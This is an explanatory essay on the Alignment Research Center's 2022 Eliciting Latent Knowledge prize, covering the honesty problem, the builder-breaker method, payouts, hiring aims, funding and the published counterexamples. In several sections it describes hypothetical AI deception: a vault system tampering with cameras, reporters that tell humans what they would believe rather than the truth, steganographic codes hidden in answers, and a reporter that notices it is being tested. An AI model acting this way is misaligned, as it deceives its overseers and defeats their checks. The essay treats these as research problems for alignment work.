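# The 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge Prize as a Way to Recruit and Train Alignment Researchers

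## The problem entrants were asked to solve

The ELK prize was a research contest run in January and February 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It addressed eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. Entrants submitted written proposals for a training method, and ARC looked for a situation in which each method would fail. It found one for every family of proposals it later described. ARC still paid out $274,000, because winning a prize had never required a full solution. It also hoped the contest would bring new people into its kind of research.

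Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He introduced it in April 2021, in *Announcing the alignment research center*, as a non-profit for research on intent alignment, which is roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Nine months later he and Mark Xu were still its only research staff, according to ARC's job notice *ARC is hiring!*. In December 2021 the two had published a long report with Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the research staff. In the notice *ARC's first technical report*, ARC recommended the report as the clearest way to understand what it was working on and offered to answer questions about it, however basic or confused.

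### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building holds a diamond and has a camera, many other sensors and many moving parts that can trap or block a burglar. No human knows how to work all of these together, so the owner has an AI system control them.

That system is built around a model that ARC calls the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People judge how good forecast footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast scores best.

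The weakness of this setup is that people judge plans by the footage. A plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture produces footage just as reassuring as a plan that stops the burglar. The search could find such a plan without anyone being able to understand what it does. More cameras would make this deception harder, and Christiano and colleagues do not object to adding them, but they did not want to rely on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor at once.

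A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after tampering must in some way have taken the tampering into account. This is the latent knowledge, where "knowledge" means roughly that something in the predictor's computation tracks the tampering and that the forecasts would be worse without it. If the owner could ask whether the footage shows what is really in the room, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the tampering worked.

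"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people have only for situations they understand. The obvious first attempt is to let a weak AI system run the vault, so that a person watching can understand everything it does, including any clumsy tampering. People label those cases, and the reporter trains on the labels. The hope is that it will still answer truthfully when a stronger system does things nobody can follow.

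### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues explore how that hope could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for inferring some from others. The two nets may divide up the world differently. In one example, the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault" or "Inside a robber's pack".

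ARC wants a reporter called the direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and sets the human's variable to match. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would believe.

Write x for a case, t(x) for the direct translator's answer and h(x) for the human simulator's. The labels come from people judging cases they understand, so on every labelled case

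t(x) = h(x) = the label.

Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, the number that measures a model's errors on its training data. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to lower that number, could arrive at either. If people sometimes mislabel a case, h has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake while training penalizes t for answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so they mostly consider the easier case, in which the losses are equal.

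The two differ after tampering that nobody can detect. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later illustrated this with two worlds that look identical on camera. The question in both is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
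| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

The owner could not find out which of the two kinds she has by testing the reporter on more cases that people can label. A human simulator makes the vault no safer than it would be with no reporter, because the search still favours plans that fool people.

### Builder and breaker

ARC treats the search for a better training strategy as a game with two roles. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker responds with a test case, which is a concrete way that the predictor and the human might think, and describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder can reply that the case is incoherent once the details are filled in, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the reply holds up, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.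 The weak AI system with its easy labels, followed by the human simulator, was one round of this game.

A counterexample has to be an obvious failure. The model must be able to interpret the question, its answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete, and it must have the information to answer correctly. This last condition is clearest when the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but answers that the event did not take place. Borderline cases of "tampering" and puzzles about what a word means don't count.

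In the report's next round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then writes the labels, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now disagrees with the label, while the direct translator agrees with it. For the first time, t and h differ on the training data, and the labels favour the direct translator.

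The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that predicts what an extremely thorough human would conclude after checking all hundred flaws. It finds flaw 9 and matches the operator's label. It is wrong only where the predictor itself missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator is wrong there too, so their losses are equal again. Later the vault's AI system finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows, a way of corrupting computer memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough simulator reports nothing wrong, because even the most careful human would not have suspected the attack. The strategy fails, and it is the builder's turn.

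The builder can try to teach the humans more, using AI assistants that do science and explain it. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but object that this approach may take too much computation. Gradient descent may learn a fact about the world with far less computation than any process that leaves humans understanding it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that also explains why. ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training the untrustworthy system would. Within that limit, the predictor may always have learned facts that the people labelling its cases don't understand, and it may represent them in a form that doesn't match human concepts. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, and all the counterexamples it gave to entrants build on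 it.

After several rounds like these, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses doubt that better data could be enough and turns to regularizers. A regularizer is a term added to the training loss to favour one kind of reporter over another. Training then minimises L + R, where L is the loss on the questions and R is the penalty. Since L is the same for both reporters, training favours the one with the smaller R. A natural choice for R is complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, which sounds simpler. The breaker replies that the model of the human has a fixed size, while the predictor can grow without any obvious limit and the dictionary may have to grow with it. Past some point, the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

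### Why ARC wanted ideas to fail quickly

Under ARC's worst-case standard, the breaker defeats a strategy by describing any plausible case in which it fails, even if the case is improbable. ARC chose this standard because it feared that a method that works on systems about as capable as humans could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another.

A failure story still has to be plausible. Christiano gave an example of one that wasn't in *My research methodology*, an earlier essay describing the method. He had imagined an AI system that predicts the world by simulating it in low-level physical detail, but found this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. However, a less extreme version of the story, with a model that was merely alien to humans, caused the same difficulty.

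This strict standard makes the work faster because it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to establish how the algorithm behaves in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought they could check a whole batch of strategies by argument alone in the time it takes to run one real experiment. Working by argument also let them study dangers that the models of 2021 were too weak to display. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that alignment theory lacked feedback loops and was too loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared much of that worry and offered the game as their answer to it.

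The method rejects strategies that might work well on the systems people actually build. Real models are much messier than Bayes nets, but the report argues that mess is unlikely to make honesty easier, so a solution should at least work in the simple case. That seems a reasonable filter, but it leaves open whether any strategy can pass. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Judging was also informal, since ARC had no formal definition of knowledge and trusted itself to recognise clear cases. An entry's failure therefore depended on ARC judging a counterexample plausible.

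The format was still unusually convenient for people outside the field. Entrants had to write an argument but didn't need a computing budget, and the report gave them many worked examples of proposals and counterexamples to imitate.

### The contest in numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepted proposals until 15 February 2022. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features of a possible world that a new strategy had to handle all at once. For instance, the predictor's net could be arbitrarily larger than the human's. The predictor might be able to tell what people would believe before it could tell what was true. Tampering might be so thorough that no later action would expose it. A strategy that forced the breaker to come up with something new could win a prize even if the strategy then failed.

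Proposals that arrived before 14 January formed a first round. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to 8 people. However, its list of winners has only seven different names, one of them an anonymous "P", and Jacob Hilton appears twice, once with a co-author. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. ARC would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

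ARC received 197 proposals, roughly 167 of them in the last month. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. If each award went to a single proposal, 28 per cent of proposals received a prize or an honorable mention, and 16 per cent received a prize. ARC also gave four people retroactive prizes, totaling $11,000, for ideas they had put forward before the contest. This money was probably in addition to the $274,000, because two of the retroactive prizes, of $3,000 and $2,000, match neither award size in the final count.

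None of these percentages is a share of people. An entrant could submit several proposals and win little more than the best one would have earned alone. The final tally covers only proposals, and the only count of entrants ARC gave in announcing its results was the 25 people in the first round.

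## What the organisers wanted and how the rules served it

Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member who could not collect a prize, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the contest "exists mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC" (*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, 2022).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in its announcement that "a major purpose" of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Another, it said, was to help people understand its research method. The announcement did not mention hiring. ARC also thought outsiders might help solve ELK, since it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. But it didn't list a solution among the major purposes, and it told entrants that it wasn't trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

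On both accounts, ARC wanted people who could learn to propose a training strategy and see how it breaks. ARC's own researchers did this work, so anyone who learned it was a possible contributor and a possible colleague. The accounts differ on how many such people the contest had to produce. ARC planned to hire one or two researchers in early 2022. If the aim was hiring, the contest could succeed by finding two excellent colleagues, even if it left everyone else confused. If the aim was to bring people into the research, what the others learned also mattered, wherever they later worked.

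Christiano and Xu were best placed to know, because they were ARC's entire research staff. Karnofsky was also an insider. He had reviewed a draft of the ELK report, and he disclosed his board seat in a footnote. However, he was trying to persuade people who would never work at ARC to enter anyway, and he made his remark about hiring as a concession at the start of that argument. He also called himself "a bit desperate to increase ARC's odds of making good hires". ARC had a reason to play down hiring, since an announcement that read like a job audition might have put off students, people happy in their jobs and anyone who doubted that ARC would want them.

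Xu and Ajeya Cotra, the third author of the ELK report, answered comments under Karnofsky's post on 6 and 7 January, and neither corrected him. This is weak evidence that he described the prize's purpose correctly, but he probably was not far wrong. Most likely, ARC hoped above all to find colleagues and also valued the teaching for its own sake.

### What ARC paid for

The two aims called for different prizes. ARC paid for new ideas, as an organisation that only wanted a solution would have, but it set its lowest prize so that an entrant could win without telling ARC anything new.

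| Reward | What an entrant had to do | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Handle every counterexample ARC had published | Understanding |
| Between $5,000 and $50,000 | Offer a promising idea ARC already knew, a new counterexample or a useful clarification | Some of each |
| $50,000 | Offer an idea ARC had not considered that looked promising enough or took a new idea to break | Novelty |
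| Retroactive prize of $1,000 to $5,000 | Have proposed an idea before the contest | Novelty |
| Feedback and answers | Send a rough outline or ask a question | Understanding |

An entrant might propose a regularizer that ARC had already tried and rejected without publishing its reasons. Her proposal doesn't advance ARC's research, but it still earns $5,000 if it survives all the published counterexamples, because she has independently reached a point that ARC's researchers had also reached. ARC can also judge the proposal easily, since it already knows what is wrong with it.

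ARC paid nobody $50,000. Its 32 prizes totalled $250,000, not counting honorable mentions. The $5,000 minimum for each prize accounts for $160,000 of that, or 64 per cent. Entrants could earn this minimum without an idea that was new to ARC, although some of the winning ideas may have been new. ARC also paid for honorable mentions, although it had promised nothing below $5,000.

ARC valued Karnofsky's proposals at three times the minimum. Asked about them later, he said he had no solutions he would be excited about for real progress on alignment, but that he now understood the ELK report well enough to nitpick it. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety, some of it with Christiano. He may have been modest about the proposals, but by his own account he gained the kind of understanding that ARC had said it wanted to support.

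Other rules protected the $5,000 prize from abuse. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with credit and a counterexample, which every later entry had to address. An idea that ARC knew to be flawed could therefore win only until ARC published the flaw. Publishing counterexamples made copying pointless and gave people a reason to enter early. The limit on rewards for multiple proposals also left little to gain from sending many weak variations.

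ARC gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for ideas they had already shared. This reduced the disadvantage of sharing an idea early instead of waiting for a cash prize. New entries also had to overcome counterexamples to these ideas, which ARC added to its existing list.

One recipient thought the credit should spread further. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, this person estimated that without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, the chance of having had the winning idea would have been about half as large. The recipient then divided the award by Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If Viteri comes first, his comment alone produces no proposal and adds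 0. If he comes second, he raises the chance from ½ to 1 and adds ½. His share is

(0 + ½) / 2 = ¼.

The recipient suggested giving Viteri 25 per cent of the prize and believed that ARC had done so.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also rewarded entrants who could play both builder and breaker. It wanted each strategy described precisely enough to implement, but it accepted a vague one if the entrant included a new counterexample showing that the whole category fails. An entrant could therefore win money by showing that her own idea fails. Anyone proposing a regularizer had to give at least one concrete case, with all nine of the listed features, in which the regularizer preferred the direct translator. ARC also warned that it would judge proposals relying on better data alone more strictly. This guidance helped newcomers avoid repeating the early rounds of the game, but it risked steering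 them towards what ARC already believed.

Entrants could also get help before they committed much time. They could email a rough outline, and ARC would try to reply with a verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", sometimes naming an issue they still had to address. ARC invited questions in the comments, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and promised to do its best to answer them all. It warned that it might run out of time if it received more proposals than expected.

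ARC promised only written help. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a reader who found the technical parts overwhelming asked whether someone could teach a Zoom class for a couple of hours. Another reader suggested a Slack group, a Discord server or a paid tutor.

### Thirty hours as a test

The ELK contest was close to a work-sample test, in which job candidates do part of the job instead of describing their experience. Entrants did a small version of the work that ARC's researchers did.

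Mark Xu explained how he would read the result in a comment under Karnofsky's post on 7 January, which he began by noting that he worked for ARC. He had in mind someone with a fairly technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in mathematics or computer science, who had not really engaged with alignment before. He would consider this person a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they came up with a decent proposal after:

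- about 10 hours of engaging with the ELK report;
- about 10 hours of thinking about it and resolving confusions, perhaps by asking questions;
- about 10 hours of trying to devise a proposal.

He set the limit at 2 to 8 hours for people who had already thought a lot about alignment, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour. Rohin Shah, who had a long background in the field, reported the next day that a proposal had taken him an hour, after perhaps five hours getting to know the report. Shah had not checked whether his proposal beat all the counterexamples.

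These figures were Xu's opinion. He added "whatever that means" to the phrase "pretty good fit", and he cited no record of how people who passed such a test later did. He wrote a week before the first round's cutoff, so he can't have had many entries to judge from. The test was most useful to the entrants themselves, since they knew how long they had worked and ARC would have had to take their word for it.

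Xu took care to deny the converse. He claimed that someone who can produce a decent proposal in the given time might be a good alignment researcher. He did not claim that a good alignment researcher can produce a proposal in the given time. Some invented numbers show how far apart these claims can be. Suppose 200 newcomers try the contest and 50 of them would make good researchers. Within thirty hours, 20 of those 50 produce a decent proposal, and so do 5 of the other 150. Then

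P(good researcher | proposal) = 20/25 = 80 per cent, but
P(proposal | good researcher) = 20/50 = 40 per cent.

A proposal is a strong sign of ability here, yet 30 good researchers fail the test and only 20 pass it.

Xu didn't explain why thirty fruitless hours wouldn't mean that someone was unsuited to the field, but a capable person might be slow to get used to a dense report or might have the wrong temperament for this particular game. Karnofsky also reported that ARC worried good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Xu would have driven away more of them if he had told readers that failure meant they were unsuited. Karnofsky thought that a general technical background was probably very important for a hire and that a background in alignment was not. He put more weight on a willingness to keep asking naive questions until the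 answers made sense.

The comments include a clear example of the hesitation ARC feared. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience had thought of two strategies after two hours of reading. They came so easily that he wondered what he had misunderstood, and he didn't want to submit them in case they wasted ARC's time. Cotra told him to email a few bullet points, and Xu confirmed that ARC would like to see them. Without the offer of feedback on rough outlines, he might well have kept his ideas to himself.

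The prize money gave some people a stronger reason to try than others. Cotra estimated that she would need about 20 hours, starting from the finished report, to have a 50 per cent chance at a $5,000 prize. That is an expected $125 an hour, before counting the chance of a larger prize. ARC's interns earned $15,000 a month, or somewhat under $90 an hour for full-time work. But Cotra had the advantage of talking often with Christiano. Across the contest, ARC paid an average of about $1,390 per proposal. If each proposal had taken Xu's 30 hours, that would be about $46 an hour, though most people received nothing.

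### The job notice

ARC was hiring at the same time. It posted a job notice on 14 December 2021, about three weeks before the contest began, according to Leo's (2022) encyclopedia entry on ARC for the Effective Altruism Forum. The notice, which ARC later archived as its early 2022 hiring round, does not mention the contest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) told people to apply, most of all, if they were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the ELK report. It thought people who already had ideas for ELK might be an especially good fit, even if the ideas didn't work. Applicants did not need a research background, though experience designing algorithms or proving theorems would help. ARC said it didn't mind reading a lot of applications.

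Candidates filled in a short form, then had a two-hour remote interview and spent a day at the office. ARC also wanted a longer trial where possible. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year.

ARC used the same document to look for the same skill in both the contest and the job notice. It did not say that a prize would lead to an interview or that job applicants should enter the contest, and anyone who wanted the job still had to apply.

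As a way to hire, the contest had some advantages over this procedure. A newcomer who followed Xu's yardstick would spend about three times as long on the problem as the interview and office day took combined. The contest could also reach people who would never have filled in the form. But a written proposal reveals little about what someone is like to work with for months. ARC continued to value longer trials, and explained on a later hiring page that most of its team members had first joined as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks.

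At least one funder treated winning as a sign of talent. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things, gave ARC a grant for an event where the contest's winners could share their research and meet each other and professional alignment researchers. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), called the case for the event straightforward because the winners were "(presumably) selected for being unusually likely to be able to contribute" and retreats had a strong record of drawing people further into the field. The fund did not cite any evidence that winning predicted later research. ARC had one or two jobs to fill and little need of such an event for its own hiring, so the grant suggests that it also cared about the winners it would not employ.

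### Money and staff time

That event is the only part of the contest with a funder on record. The amount is uncertain, because Bergal and colleagues give $54,543 in their account of the grant and $72,000 in their list of highlights. ARC did not say in its announcement who was paying for the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported ARC that year. Its *Alignment Research Center* lists two general support grants, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates the smaller grant to March 2022, just after the contest closed. Its amount is close to the $274,000 that ARC awarded in prizes, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the contest when describing the grant. ARC could spend general support on anything, so the grant may have helped pay for the prizes without Open Philanthropy choosing to fund a contest.

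The other large sum came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million earlier that year, that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return it. By 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC did not give the purpose of the grant or connect it with the prize.

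The FTX grant probably did not make the prize possible. ARC contrasted its own easy decision with the harder one facing organisations that had used FTX money for projects they would not otherwise have undertaken. It would have been odd to draw this contrast if the prize had depended on the grant. ARC also wrote that it had not spent most of the money, but that alone does not rule out a link, because it could still have spent up to $625,000, more than twice the cost of the awards.

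FTX money did go to a different ELK competition. *ftx grants*, a list of awards by the FTX Future Fund, includes $100,000 for a contest for high school and college students in the Prometheus Science Bowl.

The staff time the prize required is harder to establish. Cotra logged about 100 hours writing the ELK report, but ARC did not publish a figure for judging. If reading and answering each of the 197 proposals took an hour, the total would be about five working weeks for one person. At ARC's salaries, that time would have cost roughly $15,000 to $40,000, far less than the prizes. But judging would also have taken Christiano and Xu away from their own work on ELK.

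## What the published counterexamples taught

The contest left a public record of the teaching that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had promised. ARC answered questions in the comments under its announcement, and its results post explained how each main family of proposals fails. Anyone who read it all would have seen nearly the same argument made a dozen times against different ideas. A formula and a few numbers make that argument easier to recognise.

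### Why the wrong reporter keeps winning

Most of the families come down to choosing a regularizer. For a reporter r, training minimises

J(r) = L(r) + λR(r), where L(r) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(r(zᵢ, qᵢ), aᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the predictor's internal state in case i, qᵢ is a question about that case, and aᵢ is the human's answer. The function ℓ measures how far the reporter's answer is from the human's, so L is the average loss on n human-labelled answers. R is the regularizer, and λ is its weight.

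Suppose that R is the amount of computation a reporter needs. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The direct translator t and the human simulator h tie on the labels as before, each with a loss of 0.02. Translation takes 40 units of computation, simulation takes 10, and λ is 0.01. Then

J(t) = 0.02 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.42, but
J(h) = 0.02 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.12,

and training favours the human simulator. A different weight doesn't help, because the gap is 30λ, which is positive for every positive λ. The Alignment Research Center also let the breaker make the gap as large as it liked.

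The entrant therefore needs a test that the human simulator fails and the direct translator passes. Let R = C + D, where C is the amount of computation and D is a penalty for failing the test.

| Reporter | Label loss L | Computation C | Test penalty D | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.02 | 40 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Human simulator | 0.02 | 10 | 50 | 0.62 |
| Human simulator with a trick for passing the test | 0.02 | 12 | 0 | 0.14 |

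The test works against the plain human simulator. But the breaker can reply with a human simulator that has one extra trick, which adds 2 units and saves 50, for a net saving of 48. If the entrant stopped penalizing computation altogether, the direct translator and the modified simulator would tie at 0.02, and the training would not favour honesty.

ARC warned entrants about this in its announcement, using the phrase "get what you train for". The breaker would look for a model that chooses its answers purely to make the training loss small. An entrant had to explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the strategy would work even if it did.

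An exchange under the announcement shows how much a builder has to prove. A commenter offered a "stupid proposal" to train the reporter against a weak evaluator, punish it severely for every lie, and repeat with slightly stronger evaluators up to human level. The commenter expected it to learn never to deceive anyone. The reply was that it might instead learn to answer as the strongest human evaluator would, which earns a perfect score because nobody can produce training data beyond that level. The commenter asked how the reporter could learn to imitate the strongest evaluator when it never sees that evaluator's judgements in the early rounds. The reply was to imagine drawing reporters at random from a barrel, discarding any that made a mistake in training, and keeping the first that made none. If that one happens to imitate the human evaluator, the strategy has failed, so the builder has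 to show that training could not have picked such a reporter.

### Rewarding answers that help another AI

In its results post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) groups the prizewinners by family of proposals. Counting each team as one entry, 16 of the 29 entries belong to a single family, which proposes training a reporter that is useful to a second AI. ARC's line between an honorable mention and a prize is also clearest in this family.

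The direct translator's answers compactly convey a lot of information about what is really happening. An entrant can try to measure this by training a second model to do a task using the reporter's answers. Most often the task was to estimate the predictor's activations, which are the numbers inside its network. *ELK contest submission*, which an entrant published online, instead has the second model predict the second half of a video by way of the reporter's answers. The regularizer R is the second model's error. A human simulator should do badly on this test because its answers contain only what a person could have worked out from the footage.

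The breaker's first reply is steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. Suppose the reporter has eight equivalent ways to state that the diamond is on the pedestal. Its choice among them carries three bits, so a thousand answers carry 3,000 bits unrelated to their meaning. The second model learns the code and does its task well, but a person reading the answers sees only what a human simulator would give.

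The reporter can also use questions that people can't answer. If nobody knows whether there is a mouse under the floor, a "yes" or "no" about the mouse can stand for anything. This can even carry more information than honesty. If the true answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, an honest answer carries on average

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

while an arbitrary code can carry a full bit.

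Entrants found two main ways to block these simple codes. One was to remove everything from an answer except its meaning, for instance by allowing only "yes" and "no". The other was to require the reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. If one answer is that a thief came in through the floor, the answer about the floor must be that it has a hole in it. The reporter would then need a set of answers that describes a world a person would find believable and also spells out the message, and finding one could take an enormous amount of computation.

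The breaker now needs a world in which the reporter can easily use its answers as a code. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of questions about the dark side of the moon. What happens there has no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can answer a thousand such questions in any pattern without contradicting itself. An entrant can rule out questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves open many facts much closer to the diamond, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter might then answer "yes" or "no" to the question the owner cares about because of what the answer spells in the code.

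ARC gave an honorable mention to proposals that it could defeat with simple steganography. It thought that a reporter would essentially always have spare phrasings and unanswerable questions in which to hide a message, so breaking these proposals required no new assumption about the world. Proposals that blocked the simple codes won prizes because they forced ARC to make a more pessimistic assumption, that a reporter can easily hide a message in its choice of a consistent world. ARC admitted that this may not be feasible.

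Both kinds of proposal had failed, but an entrant who understood why only one kind won a prize knew what the breaker had to do to produce a counterexample, which a verdict of "fails" alone would not have taught. *ELK contest submission* lists steganography among its own weaknesses and proposes fixes, which suggests that at least one entrant could anticipate the problem.

### Tests that a dishonest reporter can pass

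The proposals that reward sensitivity to the world are based on the idea that only a direct translator distinguishes between two worlds that look identical on camera. They therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's state changes.

In the breaker's counterexample, the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the footage and uses the random numbers to pick one. Its answers now vary a great deal and depend on the predictor, but the owner learns nothing about the diamond from them. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received honorable mentions. The regularizer in *ELK proposal*, another published idea, favours reporters that depend on the predictor's beliefs over those that use the predictor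 only to reconstruct what a human would see. It faces a similar difficulty, because a reporter that reads random numbers off the predictor also depends on it. The lesson is that an entrant has to say what kind of variation she wants, because variation is easy to produce.

Other entrants tried to detect human simulators from their activations. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so its activations should help another AI predict what people will do. The regularizer would penalize any reporter whose activations help with this prediction. The counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can extract the model of the human from it. ARC supported this with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of encrypting a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing useful about how it works.

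One commenter thought it was absurd to suppose that an obfuscated simulator could take less computation than telling the truth. They cited an estimate that obfuscating a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years on an ordinary processor, and that running the result would take another 130 million years. ARC's side replied that obfuscation multiplies the computation a program needs by a fixed factor, while the gap between simulation and translation has no upper limit. If obfuscation makes the simulator take a trillion times more computation, the breaker supposes a predictor for which translation takes a quadrillion times more computation than simulation.

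The commenter conceded that this was enough under the contest's rules but still believed that in practice an AI could read the scrambled simulator. ARC's side agreed that gradient descent can probably learn to use a scrambled reporter's activations. But for the proposals to work, undoing the scrambling also had to be simpler than getting from the direct translator to the human simulator. I think both were right, but the contest was only about whether the proposals met that further requirement.

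Abram Demski's prizewinning family of proposals used the reporter to test hypothetical cases. For example, a person might ask what would happen if the diamond were gone. The procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone, reruns the rest of the predictor's computation, and puts further questions to the reporter. The person then judges whether the answers are consistent with each other. They should be if the reporter is a direct translator, because the change alters what the predictor represents about the diamond and the rest of the computation follows from that.

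The breaker imagines a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the computation. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and outputs what a person would say if that were true. Writing the message takes a smaller change than properly removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the procedure selects the message. The reporter then passes every consistency check. Any entrant who designs a test like this has to consider whether the reporter can detect that it is being tested.

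### Assumptions about the predictor

Some proposals fail because the predictor's representation of the world need not match how the world is arranged. The best example is Sam Marks's idea that the reporter should be continuous. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, but a human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

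This suggests penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. But training can't measure the world directly, so the entrant has to measure the change in the predictor's activations instead. The Alignment Research Center replied with a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence, but the new sentence may describe a very different world. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a human simulator's answers can easily be smoother. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

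The same stored sentences are a counterexample to the suggestion that a reporter should read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. That suggestion relied on facts about the pedestal always being stored in the same place. In a list of beliefs, their position may depend on what the predictor happened to detect first, so the direct translator could not find them by reading the same activations every time.

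A third idea was to train a sequence of reporters for predictors of increasing power. Direct translation may be the simplest option for a very basic predictor, so the first reporter might be honest. Training then penalizes each later reporter only for its difference from the one before. If each predictor is only slightly stronger than the last, updating an honest reporter should take a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because dishonesty would take a bigger change.

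The breaker answers that a predictor can acquire a completely new way of predicting. ARC's example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A model can predict the grid cell by cell, or it can track gliders, which are patterns that travel across it. A predictor might start giving the glider method 1 per cent of the weight in its forecasts. This changes the forecasts only slightly, but the honest reporter immediately needs a second dictionary. If the dictionary takes 30 units and a human simulator for the new method takes 10 (again invented numbers), training adds the simulator. The reporter is then honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

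### Giving the reporter less to work with

Other entrants tried to limit the information available to the human simulator. The human simulator needs the predicted camera footage, while the direct translator needs the earlier steps in the predictor's reasoning behind that prediction. Entrants could penalize the reporter for each activation it reads, or for reading activations from which another model can reconstruct the footage.

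Predicting a person's mistaken belief may take less information than predicting the truth. A single activation might show that the footage will look normal, which is enough to predict what people will believe, while the truth about the diamond is spread over thousands of activations. A reporter that can select which activations to read will then give the dishonest answer in exactly those cases.

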